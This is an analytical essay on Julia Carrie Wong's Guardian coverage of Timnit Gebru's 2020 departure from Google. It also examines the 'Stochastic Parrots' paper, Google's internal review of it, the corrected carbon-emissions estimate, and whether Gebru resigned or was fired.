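# Julia Carrie Wong's Guardian coverage of Timnit Gebru's 2020 exit from Google

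## Julia Carrie Wong, her Google reporting and the Gebru story

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who, until December 2020, led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, researching the harms AI systems can do. In 2020 she, Mitchell and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Such models help run search engines and digital assistants (Fortune, 2020), so the subject was close to Google's own business. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025) reports that a Google manager insisted that the company's researchers retract the paper or take their names off it. Gebru asked for further discussion and said she would resign at a later date if Google could not explain itself. She also sent a critical email to an internal mailing list. Google replied that it was accepting her resignation,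 effective immediately. On 2 December Gebru announced on Twitter that Google had fired her. Employees and outside researchers signed an open letter supporting her, and on 4 December the Guardian ran a story about the protest by Julia Carrie Wong, one of its technology reporters.

Gebru was already prominent. *Gender Shades* (2018), which she wrote with Joy Buolamwini, found that commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph of the face did much worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. She had also co-founded Black in AI, which works to bring more Black researchers into the field. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) recalled in *Google silences and then fires a Black artificial-intelligence expert* (2020) that many people in AI had taken her hiring as a sign that Google was serious about ethics research and diversity. Much of the anger at her exit fell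 on Jeff Dean, the celebrated engineer in charge of Google's AI research, whom Gebru had named in her tweet as the person who fired her. The Star's *Google scientist’s abrupt exit exposes rift in prominent AI unit* (2020) described "widespread scorn" for Dean and said that several internal critics of Google's approach to AI and ethics had left in the previous two years. Wong had often written about critics inside Google by then.

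### A labor reporter on the technology beat

Wong began as a freelancer in the San Francisco Bay Area. Her early work for the left-leaning magazine In These Times included a piece on protesters at an Apple Store who wanted job security for its guards. She then covered news and politics for SF Weekly and joined the Guardian in 2015, according to Roush's *Guardian reporter Wong leaves tech beat* (2021).

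Wong's beat at the Guardian grew to include extremism. After she reported in November 2019 that white nationalist groups were operating openly on Facebook, she received dozens of hateful messages, including a rape threat that she opened during a Thanksgiving meal with her grandmother. She later said in an interview, reported by Talking Biz News, that the job of a technology reporter "has come to include this intersection of extremism and hate".

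Wong continued to cover labor. In 2019 she reported on two groups of Google workers who accused the company of retaliating against them for raising complaints or organizing their colleagues. The details of both cases below come from other outlets, not from her stories.

The first accusation, in April, stemmed from the walkout of November 2018, when some 20,000 Google employees protested the company's handling of sexual harassment. Kowitt (2019), in *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts*, described an internal letter by two of the organizers, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton. Whittaker wrote that her role would change dramatically, and that to stay at Google she would have to give up her work on AI ethics, including her post at the AI Now Institute, an outside organization she had co-founded. She learned this after Google agreed to disband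 an AI ethics council whose membership employees had protested.

Stapleton, a marketing manager at YouTube with almost 12 years at the company, wrote that two months after the walkout she heard she would be demoted and lose half her reports. When she complained to human resources, her manager began ignoring her and she was told to take medical leave, though she was not ill. Management investigated and reversed the demotion only after she hired a lawyer.

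Google denied all of it. A spokesperson said that teams reorganize and people get new assignments all the time, and that "there has been no retaliation here." Amr Gaber, another walkout organizer, pointed to the timing, saying in a remark that Gizmodo Australia repeated that Google had never treated the two women this way before the walkout. Timing alone is limited evidence of retaliation at a company that reorganizes constantly. The reversal of Stapleton's demotion is harder to explain as routine, although the account of it is Stapleton's own.

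In the second case, both sides agreed that Google had fired people but disagreed about why. On 25 November 2019 it dismissed four software engineers, Rebecca Rivers, Laurence Berland, Paul Duke and Sophie Waldman. The company told staff that the four had repeatedly broken data security rules by opening documents unrelated to their jobs. *Google Employees Fired Amid Activism Plan Federal Labor Complaint* (Bergen and Eidelson, 2019) reports that the four said the real reason was their organizing, above all against Google's work for US Customs and Border Protection. They planned to complain to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that polices employers' treatment of workers who organize. The board can order a company to reinstate people and give them back pay, but it cannot impose punitive damages or hold executives personally liable.

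The board acted a year later, on the day Gebru announced her firing. Abril (2020), in *Google illegally fired two activist employees, federal labor board alleges*, reported a complaint accusing Google of spying on workers who were organizing and then illegally firing two of them. The two were Berland and Kathryn Spiers, though Spiers was not among the four. A complaint is a formal accusation that still has to go before a judge, so it did not establish that the engineers were right, but it did mean that a federal agency had found at least part of their account worth prosecuting.

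Whittaker provided a direct link between these cases and Gebru's when she called Google's treatment of Gebru "retaliation" in a Twitter post that Fortune (2020) quoted on 3 December. Reporters could write that Google had fired the engineers and leave only the motive open, but whether Google had fired Gebru was itself in dispute.

### The article of 4 December 2020

Google News lists the Guardian article "More than 1,200 Google workers condemn firing of AI scientist Timnit Gebru" under Wong's byline. The article's web address contains its date. Bruce Hahne, a former Google employee, included that address in a roundup of the coverage in *Google's targeted firing of Timnit Gebru* (alphabetworkers, 2020). The author of this account did not read the article and so cannot describe whom Wong interviewed, how she presented Google's side or what she made of the paper. A limited search found no other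 article on Gebru under her byline. The Guardian's later stories on the affair can be credited to her only if they carry her name.

The Guardian headline puts the workers first and Gebru second, which suits a reporter with Wong's background. The list of signatories was growing fast, so the headline's number holds only for the time it was written. By midmorning in California that same Friday, Kahn (2020), in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*, had counted nearly 600 from Google. The headline also treats the firing as a fact. Google News shows seven other complete headlines beside it. In five of them Gebru "says" that Google fired her, which leaves the question open. The other two, on stories by Zoe Schiffer and by Drew Harwell and Nitasha Tiku, state that Google fired her. The Guardian was therefore in the minority in this small sample, though one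 could read its "firing" as the workers' description of what they were condemning. Editors usually write newspaper headlines, so the word may not have been Wong's choice.

### The comparison with Andy Rubin

On 10 December CJR quoted a tweet in which Wong compared Gebru's exit with that of Andy Rubin, the creator of the Android phone software. She wrote that Google had given Rubin "$90m and a hero's farewell" despite credible allegations of sexual misconduct, while Gebru was "unceremoniously fired for a somewhat critical email" about problems that Google had admitted.

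The Rubin part of this comes from a New York Times investigation of October 2018, which The Press Democrat ran as *Google paid top executive $90 million exit package despite sexual misconduct claims*. The phrase "hero's farewell" is from its first sentence. When Rubin left Google in October 2014, Larry Page, then the chief executive, praised him publicly without mentioning a sexual misconduct claim against him. According to two company executives who spoke anonymously to the Times, an employee with whom Rubin had been having an affair had accused him of coercing her into oral sex in a hotel room in 2013. Google investigated and found her claim credible, and Page asked for Rubin's resignation. The company could have fired him and paid him little or nothing, but it agreed to pay him about $2 million a month for four years.

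Rubin denied coercing anyone, called the reporting on his pay wildly exaggerated and blamed a smear campaign by his ex-wife. Fleishman (2018) pointed out in *Google Paid Android Inventor Andy Rubin $90 Million to Keep Quiet* that Google did not deny the substance of the story. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the company had fired 48 people for sexual harassment in the previous two years, a period that did not include 2014. He said that 13 of them were senior managers or above and that none had received an exit package.

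*Google Gave Android Inventor Accused of Sexual Misconduct $150 Million Stock Grant* (Rosenblatt and De Vynck, 2019) reported shareholders' allegation in a lawsuit that Page had awarded Rubin a $150 million stock grant without the board's approval and obtained a "rubber stamp" from a board committee eight days later. A lawyer for the plaintiffs said the newly public material confirmed both the large payouts and an internal finding of misconduct. Wong therefore had fairly firm grounds for the $90 million figure and the word "credible", though "credible" was Google's reported judgment and no court had ruled on the accusation.

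The comparison is a strong complaint about Google's priorities, because Google chose how to handle both departures. It paid Rubin generously with no legal obligation to do so, even though it reportedly believed he had coerced an employee. It cut Gebru off at once, though she had offered to discuss a leaving date and had complained about how the company treated people. Employees protested over both. The 2018 walkout followed the Times story, and alphabetworkers traced the open letter for Gebru to the online account that the walkout's organizers had set up.

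The comparison is weaker as an explanation of why Google behaved so differently. The Times itself suggested that Google paid Rubin to keep him from working for a rival and to avoid a messy lawsuit. Rubin had built one of Google's most valuable products, which gave him far more bargaining power than the co-head of a research team. Pichai's 48 dismissals support this explanation, because they suggest that ordinary employees accused of harassment got no hero's farewell either. A better test of whether Google punished criticism more harshly than misconduct would compare people of similar rank. The coverage also gives no figure for anything Google may have paid Gebru, so the financial terms of the two exits cannot be compared.

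Google's rules changed in the six years between the two exits. Abril (2020) reported in *Alphabet to fund $310 million diversity initiative to settle sexual misconduct lawsuit* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, settled the shareholder suits in September 2020 and committed $310 million to diversity and inclusion. Alphabet also agreed to stop paying severance to anyone fired for misconduct or under investigation for sexual misconduct, according to an Associated Press story in The Columbian. The company had therefore given up deals like Rubin's by the time Gebru left, which makes the tweet out of date as a description of Google's policy, though a defender of Wong could fairly answer that it took a lawsuit to change it. Wong may also have had the settlement in mind when she wrote of problems that Google had admitted, but CJR did not report which problems she meant, and a settlement is not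 in itself an admission.

Rubin's spokesman said that Rubin had left of his own accord, though the Times reported that Page had pushed him out. Gebru, by contrast, said that Google had pushed her out, while Google called it a resignation. In her tweet, Wong sides with the account that Gebru was forced out and attributes this to an email, as Gebru did on the day. She doesn't mention the paper or the conditions Gebru had set. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* had published the email in full, and "somewhat critical" looks like an understatement. In it Gebru told colleagues to stop writing diversity documents because there was "zero accountability", and asked whether the treatment of her paper was something that only happened to "people like me who are constantly dehumanized".

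None of this is strong evidence about Wong's news story. The tweet is good evidence of her opinion within about a week of the exit, and it shows that she saw Gebru as she had portrayed the walkout organizers and the engineers, as a worker whose employer had treated her badly. Readers of the article might reasonably keep that in mind. But reporters with firm views often write fair articles, editors check their work, and a tweet has no room for the other side's case. CJR gave no date for the tweet, so it is unclear whether Wong posted it before or after she filed her story.

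On 28 April 2021, less than five months after the article, Roush reported that Wong, by then a senior technology reporter, was leaving the technology beat to cover other subjects at the Guardian. Wong wrote only that she was "very excited to start covering *other things*" and grateful to the paper for letting her make the change. She gave no reason connected with Google.

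## The paper and Google's review: quality control or censorship

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), the paper that Google wanted withdrawn, surveyed other people's research on large language models and asked whether the benefits of building ever bigger ones outweighed the drawbacks. It contains no new experiments. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, led the work with Gebru. Models were growing very fast at the time. BERT, which helps run Google's search engine, had 340 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. Switch-C, which Google researchers described in January 2021, had 1.57 trillion parameters and was trained on 745 gigabytes.

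### The argument

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" begins with energy use. It cites a 2019 estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that one training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, when an average person accounts for about 5 tonnes a year. That estimate later proved far too high. The paper also cites a calculation that raising a machine translation score by 0.1 points could cost $150,000 in computing, which shuts out most universities and poorer countries. It then argues that the people harmed by the emissions are not the ones who benefit from the models. Rising seas threaten the Maldives, but nobody was building models of similar size for Dhivehi, the language spoken there. This last argument depends on the emissions being large enough to matter, while the point about money holds even if the electricity is clean.

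Their next worry was that a huge collection of training text isn't automatically representative. GPT-2, an earlier model from OpenAI, learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filtering can make the imbalance worse. The developers of the collection behind Switch-C removed every page containing one of about 400 "bad" words, most of them about sex. That gets rid of pornography, but also pages that gay and transgender people write for each other.

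Such collections of text soon become too big for anyone to describe after the fact, a problem "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" calls "documentation debt". Nobody can trace a model's faults to their source without knowing what is in the text. The paper proposes that developers collect only as much text as they can afford to document. This is its most practical proposal and probably its most expensive. The paper does not estimate how much performance developers would lose by collecting less text.

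Models also pick up bias from their training data. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cited findings that BERT associates mentions of disability with negative words, and that models like GPT-3 can produce abusive text from harmless prompts. Testing catches only some of these problems, because the automatic tools that score text for abuse are unreliable and tend to give worse scores to sentences that merely name a marginalized group. Testers also have to know in advance which groups to check.

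"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" takes its title from its argument about meaning. The paper argues that because a language model learns from text alone, any sense a reader finds in its output comes from the reader. It describes such a model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". Fluent output misleads people because they assume someone meant it. In one case, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them". The paper argues that researchers were misleading themselves in a similar way, by treating high scores on comprehension tests as progress when models could pass by exploiting accidental clues in the questions.

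The paper's parrot image has held up worst. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). A computer checked every step, and the community behind the checking software, Lean, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A system that stitched phrases together haphazardly would have almost no chance of finding such a proof. Defenders of the image could answer that the checker, not the model, guarantees the result, but a checker can only reject bad proofs, and something still had to find a good one. They could more plausibly say that their point was about communication, not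 mathematical skill.

The proof doesn't affect the paper's other claims, however. A model can excel at number theory and still describe disabled people in hostile terms, use a lot of electricity, and be trained on text that nobody has catalogued.

### Who wrote it

Sources disagree about the number of authors. The published version lists four: Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major of the University of Washington; Gebru, who by then gave Black in AI as her affiliation; and "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", a pseudonym for Margaret Mitchell. In a closing note, the authors explained that seven people had done the work and that their employer had required some of them to remove their names. Bender (2021) named the other three as Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, the slides for a talk that September.

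Five people from Google and two from the university wrote the paper, which fits Jeff Dean's statement that Gebru wrote it with four fellow Googlers and some outsiders. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) counted six coauthors, four of them at Google, which is also right if the count leaves out Gebru.

### One day's notice

Dean set out Google's case in an email to staff on 3 December, which Platformer published together with Gebru's. He began by writing that Google requires two weeks for internal review, but that the authors shared this paper only a day before its deadline and it went to the conference before the reviewers had responded.

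Gebru's email predates Dean's but addresses many of the same points. She said she had told public relations and policy staff about the paper before anyone started writing it, and that in two months she had heard nothing from them except requests for updates. She also said she had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comments. The published version gives this some support, since it thanks 26 people by name, including Strubell.

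None of this contradicts Dean, since telling the policy staff that a paper is coming is different from giving it to them, and colleagues' comments are not company approval. He also seems to have been right about the dates. Vice reported that Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and that it was approved the next day.

The paper's approval weakens Dean's complaint that it was submitted too early. Dean acknowledged the approval but did not say who had given it. If someone at Google cleared the paper before the reviewers had responded, that person was at least partly at fault, and the authors had not simply bypassed the review process.

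It is also doubtful that Google usually enforced the two-week requirement. Vice cited a letter from Google Walkout for Real Change, the group behind the 2018 walkout. According to the letter, which drew on internal review data, most approvals came right before the deadline and 41% came after it. Android Central's *Google's latest AI ethics controversy is a product of its own hubris* reported that Gebru denied there was any hard and fast policy. The 41% figure comes from people on Gebru's side, and Vice did not report how many papers it covers or from which years. Even if the true share were half that, lateness alone would be a strange reason to block a paper.

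Short notice could explain a hurried first review in October, but not the order to withdraw the paper in late November, which is a further problem for Dean. According to Simonite in WIRED, an executive named Megan Kacholia called Gebru into a last-minute video meeting and ordered her to retract the paper or take the Google names off it. About six weeks had passed since the approval, three times the period that Google said it needed. The paper had not yet been published either, and Bender told MIT Technology Review that the conference would still put it through a substantial review of its own.

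### How Google gave its feedback

Dean wrote that the authors had received feedback explaining why the paper fell short. According to Gebru, she learned at the meeting only that "it has been decided" that she must retract it. After she asked for reasons, she was told that her manager could read her a document marked privileged and confidential. She was not allowed to know who had contributed to it or what process they had followed. She wrote a detailed reply to the points she could make out and, she said, was only told again to retract the paper.

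Both accounts can be true, since hearing a document read aloud is a kind of feedback. Gebru had made learning the reviewers' names one of her conditions for staying, but Dean had a reasonable case for withholding them because scientific journals commonly keep referees anonymous. Journals also send authors the comments in writing, though, and usually let them respond or revise. In remarks quoted by MIT Technology Review, Dean said he wanted Google's internal review to "rival peer-reviewed journals" in rigor and thoughtfulness. If Gebru's description is accurate, the process fell well short of that.

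### The missing research

Dean criticized the paper's content, writing that it "ignored too much relevant research". He said it discussed the environmental impact of large models but disregarded later work showing much greater efficiency, and that it raised concerns about bias without considering recent work on reducing it.

The complaint that the paper left out relevant research deserves to be taken seriously, because a survey's value depends on its coverage. Bender, a co-author, told UW News that it was the first exhaustive review of the literature on the risks of large language models, so she should expect complaints about omissions.

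The early draft that MIT Technology Review obtained from Bender had 128 references. It mentioned several efforts to reduce the size and computing requirements of language models and to measure their bias, and argued that these had not been enough. Dean's charge was therefore too strong on efficiency, at least for that draft. The published version discusses smaller relatives of BERT that perform about as well as the original, and campaigns for "green AI," which would reward efficiency as well as accuracy. But it has 158 references, including work from January 2021, so it can't show exactly what Google's reviewers read in 2020.

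Dean's criticism about bias was stronger. Even the published version contains much more about measuring bias than about reducing it. It treats filtering offensive words mainly as a source of new harm and mentions further training as a possible remedy only in passing. The authors would probably reply that the real problem is the choice of text, which technical fixes don't address. That is a reasonable position, but readers of a survey would want to know what the fixes had achieved.

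The remedy seems odd, since authors can normally repair an omission by adding a few paragraphs. Bender said she was "very open" to suggestions for further references, and Gebru wrote that she had been working on a revision plan when the order came. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google AI researcher in Montreal, said that reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review". He was describing his own experience, not company policy, but it suggests that Google held this paper to a standard it did not apply to everyone.

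### The 284-tonne estimate

In April 2021, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) showed that the 284-tonne emissions figure was 88 times too high. Dean was a co-author.

Strubell's team had been estimating the emissions of a neural architecture search, in which a computer tries out thousands of designs for a model and keeps the best. Google researchers had run such a search to find a design called the Evolved Transformer. Strubell's team had no access to Google's energy data, so they multiplied the number of chips by the number of training steps, the hours per step and the emissions per chip per hour:

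8 × 979,000,000 × 0.00028 × 0.2855 pounds ≈ 626,000 pounds, or 284 tonnes

This assumed that Google had tried out every design at full size. It had actually used a small stand-in that needed one chip instead of eight and less than half the time per step:

1 × 979,000,000 × 0.00012 × 0.2855 pounds ≈ 33,500 pounds, or 15.2 tonnes

That correction alone reduces the estimate by a factor of 18.7. Google's faster chips and more efficient data center reduce it by roughly another factor of five, to 3.2 tonnes. This is about what three passengers emit on a round trip between San Francisco and New York.

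Strubell later defended the estimate on Twitter as completely reasonable given what outsiders knew in 2019, and said that Google's figures were better mainly because they drew on proprietary information. This defense is only partly convincing, because proprietary information explains the factor of five, but the larger error came from misunderstanding a search that Google's researchers had described in print. But Patterson and colleagues, who included everyone who wrote that description, admitted that they had scattered the necessary details over several subsections.

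Bender and colleagues repeated the error and made it slightly worse by writing that the "training procedure" had emitted 284 tonnes, which does not distinguish a one-time search from the ordinary training of a model. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) calculated that training one medium-sized Evolved Transformer emits only 2.4 kilograms. It listed the parrots paper among those that had passed on the faulty estimate, and called this understandable.

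None of this vindicates Google's review, because the correction came out about five months after the order to retract, too late for Gebru and her coauthors to cite in 2020. Google did have the underlying information, since the search had run on its own machines in December 2018. If the reviewers knew the figure was wrong, telling the authors would have been the most useful thing they could do. There is no sign that they told them. Dean's email complained of missing research but did not mention a wrong number, and the number was still in the paper when it appeared in March 2021.

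The correction also weakened the paper's argument less than the factor of 88 suggests. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 had emitted 552 tonnes, nearly twice the discredited figure. So "Stochastic Parrots" had used a bad example to make a true point, that training one very large model could emit hundreds of tonnes. But the same team estimated that training a Google translation model with more than three times as many parameters emitted only 4.3 tonnes, because only a small part of the model is active at any moment and it ran in a cleaner data center. Dean had this kind of efficiency in mind, and it does count against treating size alone as the problem.

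In their 2022 paper Patterson and colleagues went further and predicted that if developers followed good practice, total emissions from training would level off and then shrink within the decade. They reported that machine learning had used 10% to 15% of Google's energy in sample weeks of 2019, 2020 and 2021, with no upward trend. By July 2024 people were debating why data center emissions were rising. Fortune's *Google chief scientist Jeff Dean* (2024) reported Dean's view that AI had not caused most of the increase. The increase doesn't refute the prediction, which covered only training, but people were clearly still worried about energy use.

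### Review or censorship

Every large company checks what its employees publish, if only to protect trade secrets, and blocking a bad paper is not censorship. The protesters used "research censorship" more narrowly, to mean blocking a paper because its conclusions are unwelcome. Google's review was censorship in this sense if Google would have been more lenient with a flattering paper that had the same faults.

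Google had recently given people reason to doubt it. In June 2020 the company launched a review for "sensitive topics", according to The Verge's *Google reportedly asked employees to ‘strike a positive tone’ in research paper* (2020). Dave and Dastin, who broke the story for Reuters that December, reported that researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before working on subjects such as face analysis or the categorization of people by race, gender or politics. In at least three cases Google had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light.

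The fullest example concerns a paper on software that recommends content. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), drawing on the Reuters story, reports that shortly before publication a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. A journal referee who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to ask for a positive tone, although the request could be read as ordinary editing. The same story listed bias in Google's own services among the sensitive topics, and language models were becoming part of those services.

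Dave, Dastin and Russell noted that Reuters could not confirm that Gebru's paper had gone through the new process. Dean called the review "regular" but also said that a "cross functional team" had carried it out, which suggests that people from outside research took part. The Reuters story shows that managers at Google sometimes tried to soften criticism of its technology, but it does not show that they did so with Gebru's paper.

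Even so, it is hard to believe that quality was the only concern. Google seems to have often accepted late papers, at least one of its researchers had never had a literature review checked, and Gebru's team got no chance to fix the faults that Dean described. Google reported in its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) that it had since changed research review "to increase consistency and transparency". The most charitable explanation, which may well be right, is that managers looked harder at this paper because it dealt with a technology central to the business, where mistakes would be embarrassing. But a company that looks harder at papers criticizing its products will also find more reasons to block them, whether or not anyone intends to suppress anything. Publishing the confidential document would help to settle the matter, and Google has good reason to do so if its objections were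 purely scientific.

Removing the employees' names, one of the options Google offered, would have separated the company from the paper's conclusions without fixing any of the alleged flaws. A company may reasonably refuse to lend its name to work it thinks is poor, and Google did not stop Bender from publishing, so "censorship" is too strong a word for what happened to the text. It better describes what happened to Prabhakaran, Díaz and Hutchinson, whom the published paper thanks for their comments as if they had only read it.

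## Fired or resigned: the two accounts of the exit

Gebru's last two weeks at Google began on 19 November 2020, when Megan Kacholia told her to retract the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Kacholia was a vice president at Google Research and the boss of Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, reports that Kacholia gave her until 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving.

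On Thanksgiving Day Bengio read Gebru the confidential document listing the paper's supposed flaws. According to her memory and her notes from the time, its writers said the paper handled topics "casually" and was too bleak, but suggested no specific edits. She spent much of the holiday writing a six-page answer, titled "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google", and sent it to Kacholia on Friday. In an interview with MIT Technology Review (2020) she recalled writing that she hoped for "further conversation rather than just further orders". On Monday 30 November Kacholia replied, asking her to confirm that she had retracted the paper or removed the names.

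By then Gebru was driving across the country on a planned vacation. On Tuesday 1 December she sent two emails, which press reports have often confused with each other.

### The two emails

Gebru addressed the first email to Kacholia. According to Simonite, she offered to take herself off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. If Google refused, she would leave after taking time to make sure her team would not be too destabilized. A Bloomberg story on NDTV also reported that she planned to resign "after a transition period".

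The second email went to Google Brain Women and Allies, an internal mailing list at the AI lab that housed Gebru's team. Colleagues there were writing a document on how few women the organization had hired. By Gebru's account, women made up about 14% of that year's recruits. She told her colleagues that such documents achieved nothing and described how managers had treated her over the paper. She set no conditions in this email and, as VentureBeat pointed out, did not mention resigning.

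Gebru had put her conditions to one executive, but The New York Times seems to have merged that email with the one she sent to the group. In *Google Researcher Says She Was Fired Over Paper Highlighting Bias in A.I.*, Metz and Wakabayashi (2020) first described the group email and then wrote that "in the email sent Tuesday evening" Gebru had said she would resign if Google did not answer her concerns. A reader would conclude that she had told many colleagues she might quit, which would have made it harder for her to back down and easier for Google to argue that she had already made up her mind.

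Google answered the next day. Gebru was in Austin, Texas, on the evening of Wednesday 2 December when someone she managed messaged her, "You resigned??" She then found an email from Kacholia in her personal inbox. Google had cut off her work account, and Kacholia had already told Gebru's team that she had resigned. Data Center Dynamics quoted Alex Hanna, a fellow researcher, as saying it was "incredibly wild" to hear this from a vice president when it wasn't true.

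### Kacholia's reply

Gebru posted the main part of Kacholia's email on Twitter, and Heavy's *A Top Google AI Researcher Says She Was Fired Because of Email* reproduced it. Kacholia thanked her for making her conditions clear, turned down the first two and wrote, "We respect your decision to leave Google as a result". She added that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects" because parts of the previous night's email to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". She said Google was therefore accepting the resignation "immediately, effective today".

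This is the most useful document in the dispute because Kacholia wrote it before the public argument started. It partly supports Google's account, since she treated Gebru as having decided to leave. But she also acknowledged that Gebru had proposed to leave later, and she explained the earlier date by citing Gebru's conduct, although employers don't normally need to fault someone's behavior to accept a resignation.

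Kacholia said Gebru was leaving because Google had refused her conditions, and had to leave at once because of her email to the list. Gebru's summary on Twitter, that Dean had fired her for that email, was too simple because it left out the conditions. She also wrote that evening, "No one told me that I was fired". "Fired" was her description of what Google had done, and Google never used the word.

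### Resignation, dismissal and the case in between

In both sides' accounts, Gebru's email to Kacholia was a conditional resignation. It said she would leave, at a date to be agreed, if Google did not meet her stated conditions. The two sides disagree about whether she or Google ended her employment when Google refused them.

Google argues that Gebru said she would leave if it did not meet her conditions, it did not meet them, and so she resigned. This argument has some merit, because nobody made Gebru bring up leaving, and a company must be able to reject an ultimatum without being accused of firing the person who issued it.

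But the conclusion doesn't quite follow. If someone says she will leave unless she gets what she wants, and she doesn't get it, one can conclude at most that she is going to leave, not that she has left. She may still change her mind, as people who make such threats often do. In NPR's *Ousted Black Google Researcher*, Bobby Allyn reported Gebru's position that she had threatened to resign but never offered to. Misbar's fact-check *Google’s Prominent AI Researcher Resigned* (2020) drew the same distinction and concluded that Google had ended her contract unilaterally.

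Kacholia could easily have avoided the dispute by refusing the conditions and asking Gebru when she wanted to leave. If Gebru had then named a date, she would have found it very hard to say that Google had fired her.

Google could reasonably have wanted Gebru gone quickly, rather than have a manager stay for weeks after threatening to quit and telling colleagues that their diversity work was pointless. But that would be a motive for Google to end her employment, so it supports Gebru's account that Google did.

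California's rules on unemployment benefits cover situations much like this one, and officials applying them have had to distinguish quitting from being fired in a great many cases. The rules decide only who can claim benefits, so they cannot settle whether Google treated Gebru lawfully. California EDD's *Voluntary Quit VQ 5*, guidance from the state's Employment Development Department, tells officials to look for the "moving party", whoever set off the events that ended the job. If both sides want to part, the moving party is whoever acted first to end the relationship.

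California EDD's *Voluntary Quit VQ 135* describes a worker who gave notice on 24 October that she would quit on 15 November. Her employer let her work only until 31 October. The state's appeals board held that the employer had discharged her, because she lost wages she would otherwise have earned. In another case, the board treated the exit as a resignation because the employer sent the worker away on 26 December, five days earlier than planned, but paid wages to the end of the month.

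Vice therefore overstated California law when it said that a worker is considered fired if she gives a leaving date and the company ends her job immediately. Whether she was fired also depends on whether she loses pay, and Gebru had not given a date. Kacholia told her to expect a final paycheck, which suggests that her wages stopped that day but doesn't rule out later payment. Google's account would be much stronger under these rules if the company had agreed on a date with her and paid her until then while keeping her out of the office.

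The precedent most helpful to Google involves a worker who said she would leave as soon as her employer found a replacement. The board ruled that she had resigned, even though the employer controlled the timing. But that worker had already decided to go, whereas Gebru had left open whether she would go at all.

The rules also allow for an honest misunderstanding, in which each side reasonably believes the other ended the job. The board counts this as neither a resignation nor a discharge. Kacholia may have sincerely read Gebru's email as a resignation, but she can't have misunderstood the timing, since she wrote that she was bringing the date forward.

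The benefit rules favor Gebru, though by less than her supporters suggested. The same is true of another of Vice's objections, that Bengio was unaware of any resignation. Gebru had written to his boss, so his ignorance is weak evidence of what she wrote. It does suggest that Google removed one of his senior staff without consulting him, which would be a strange way to handle an ordinary resignation.

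### The email that is not public

The email in which Gebru set her conditions is not public in full, but both sides have described it and nearly agree on the main point. Dean wrote that if Google did not meet her demands "she would leave Google and work on an end date". Gebru said in The Next Web (2020) that she would "work on a last date". MIT Technology Review reported that she wanted to negotiate the date after her vacation.

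Gebru was less forthcoming in one of her first tweets. She wrote that she had asked for "simple conditions" and would respond when she got back, but did not mention that she had raised the possibility of leaving. Anyone who read only that tweet would not have understood why Google said she had resigned.

The full text of Gebru's email could still matter, because "I resign unless you do this" is closer to a resignation than "if you can't do this, we should discuss my leaving", and a paraphrase can easily turn one into the other. The text would also show how many conditions she set. Kacholia refused "#1 and #2", which leaves open whether there was a third that Google might have accepted. Google is better placed to produce the email, since Gebru lost access to her work account. Until someone does, the strongest evidence is Dean's paraphrase, and even he described her leaving date as still to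 be worked out.

### Dean's message to staff

Dean wrote to Google's research staff on Thursday 3 December and later put the message online. He criticised the paper and said Gebru had demanded the identity of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted about it and their exact feedback. He wrote that Google accepted and respected "her decision to resign".

His tone was friendly. He acknowledged that the authors had been extremely disappointed, called Gebru a respected researcher and expected her to do great work elsewhere. But he also wrote that he felt bad that hundreds of employees had received an email from her "telling you to stop work on critical DEI programs" (diversity, equity and inclusion). "Please don't," he added, though he said he understood the frustration with the pace of progress.

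Dean had grounds for this complaint. In the text that Platformer published, Gebru dismissed Google's diversity targets, calls for more mentoring and what she called "random discussions" nearly as strongly as she dismissed the documents. The head of a research division could fairly worry about a manager sending that to a large mailing list.

Dean left out what Gebru wanted people to do instead. She suggested "focusing on leadership accountability" and considering what pressure could come from outside the company. Her example was the Congressional Black Caucus, a group of Black members of Congress, which she believed had first forced technology companies to report their diversity figures. She was telling colleagues to replace methods she thought had failed with others that would have been much less comfortable for Google. An employee who had read only Dean's message would probably have thought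 she wanted them to give up on diversity altogether.

Dean's account of the exit had a larger gap, because he did not tell staff that Google had chosen the leaving date or that Kacholia had justified it by citing the list email. He mentioned the resignation and the list email in consecutive paragraphs, as if they were separate matters, although Kacholia had connected them the day before.

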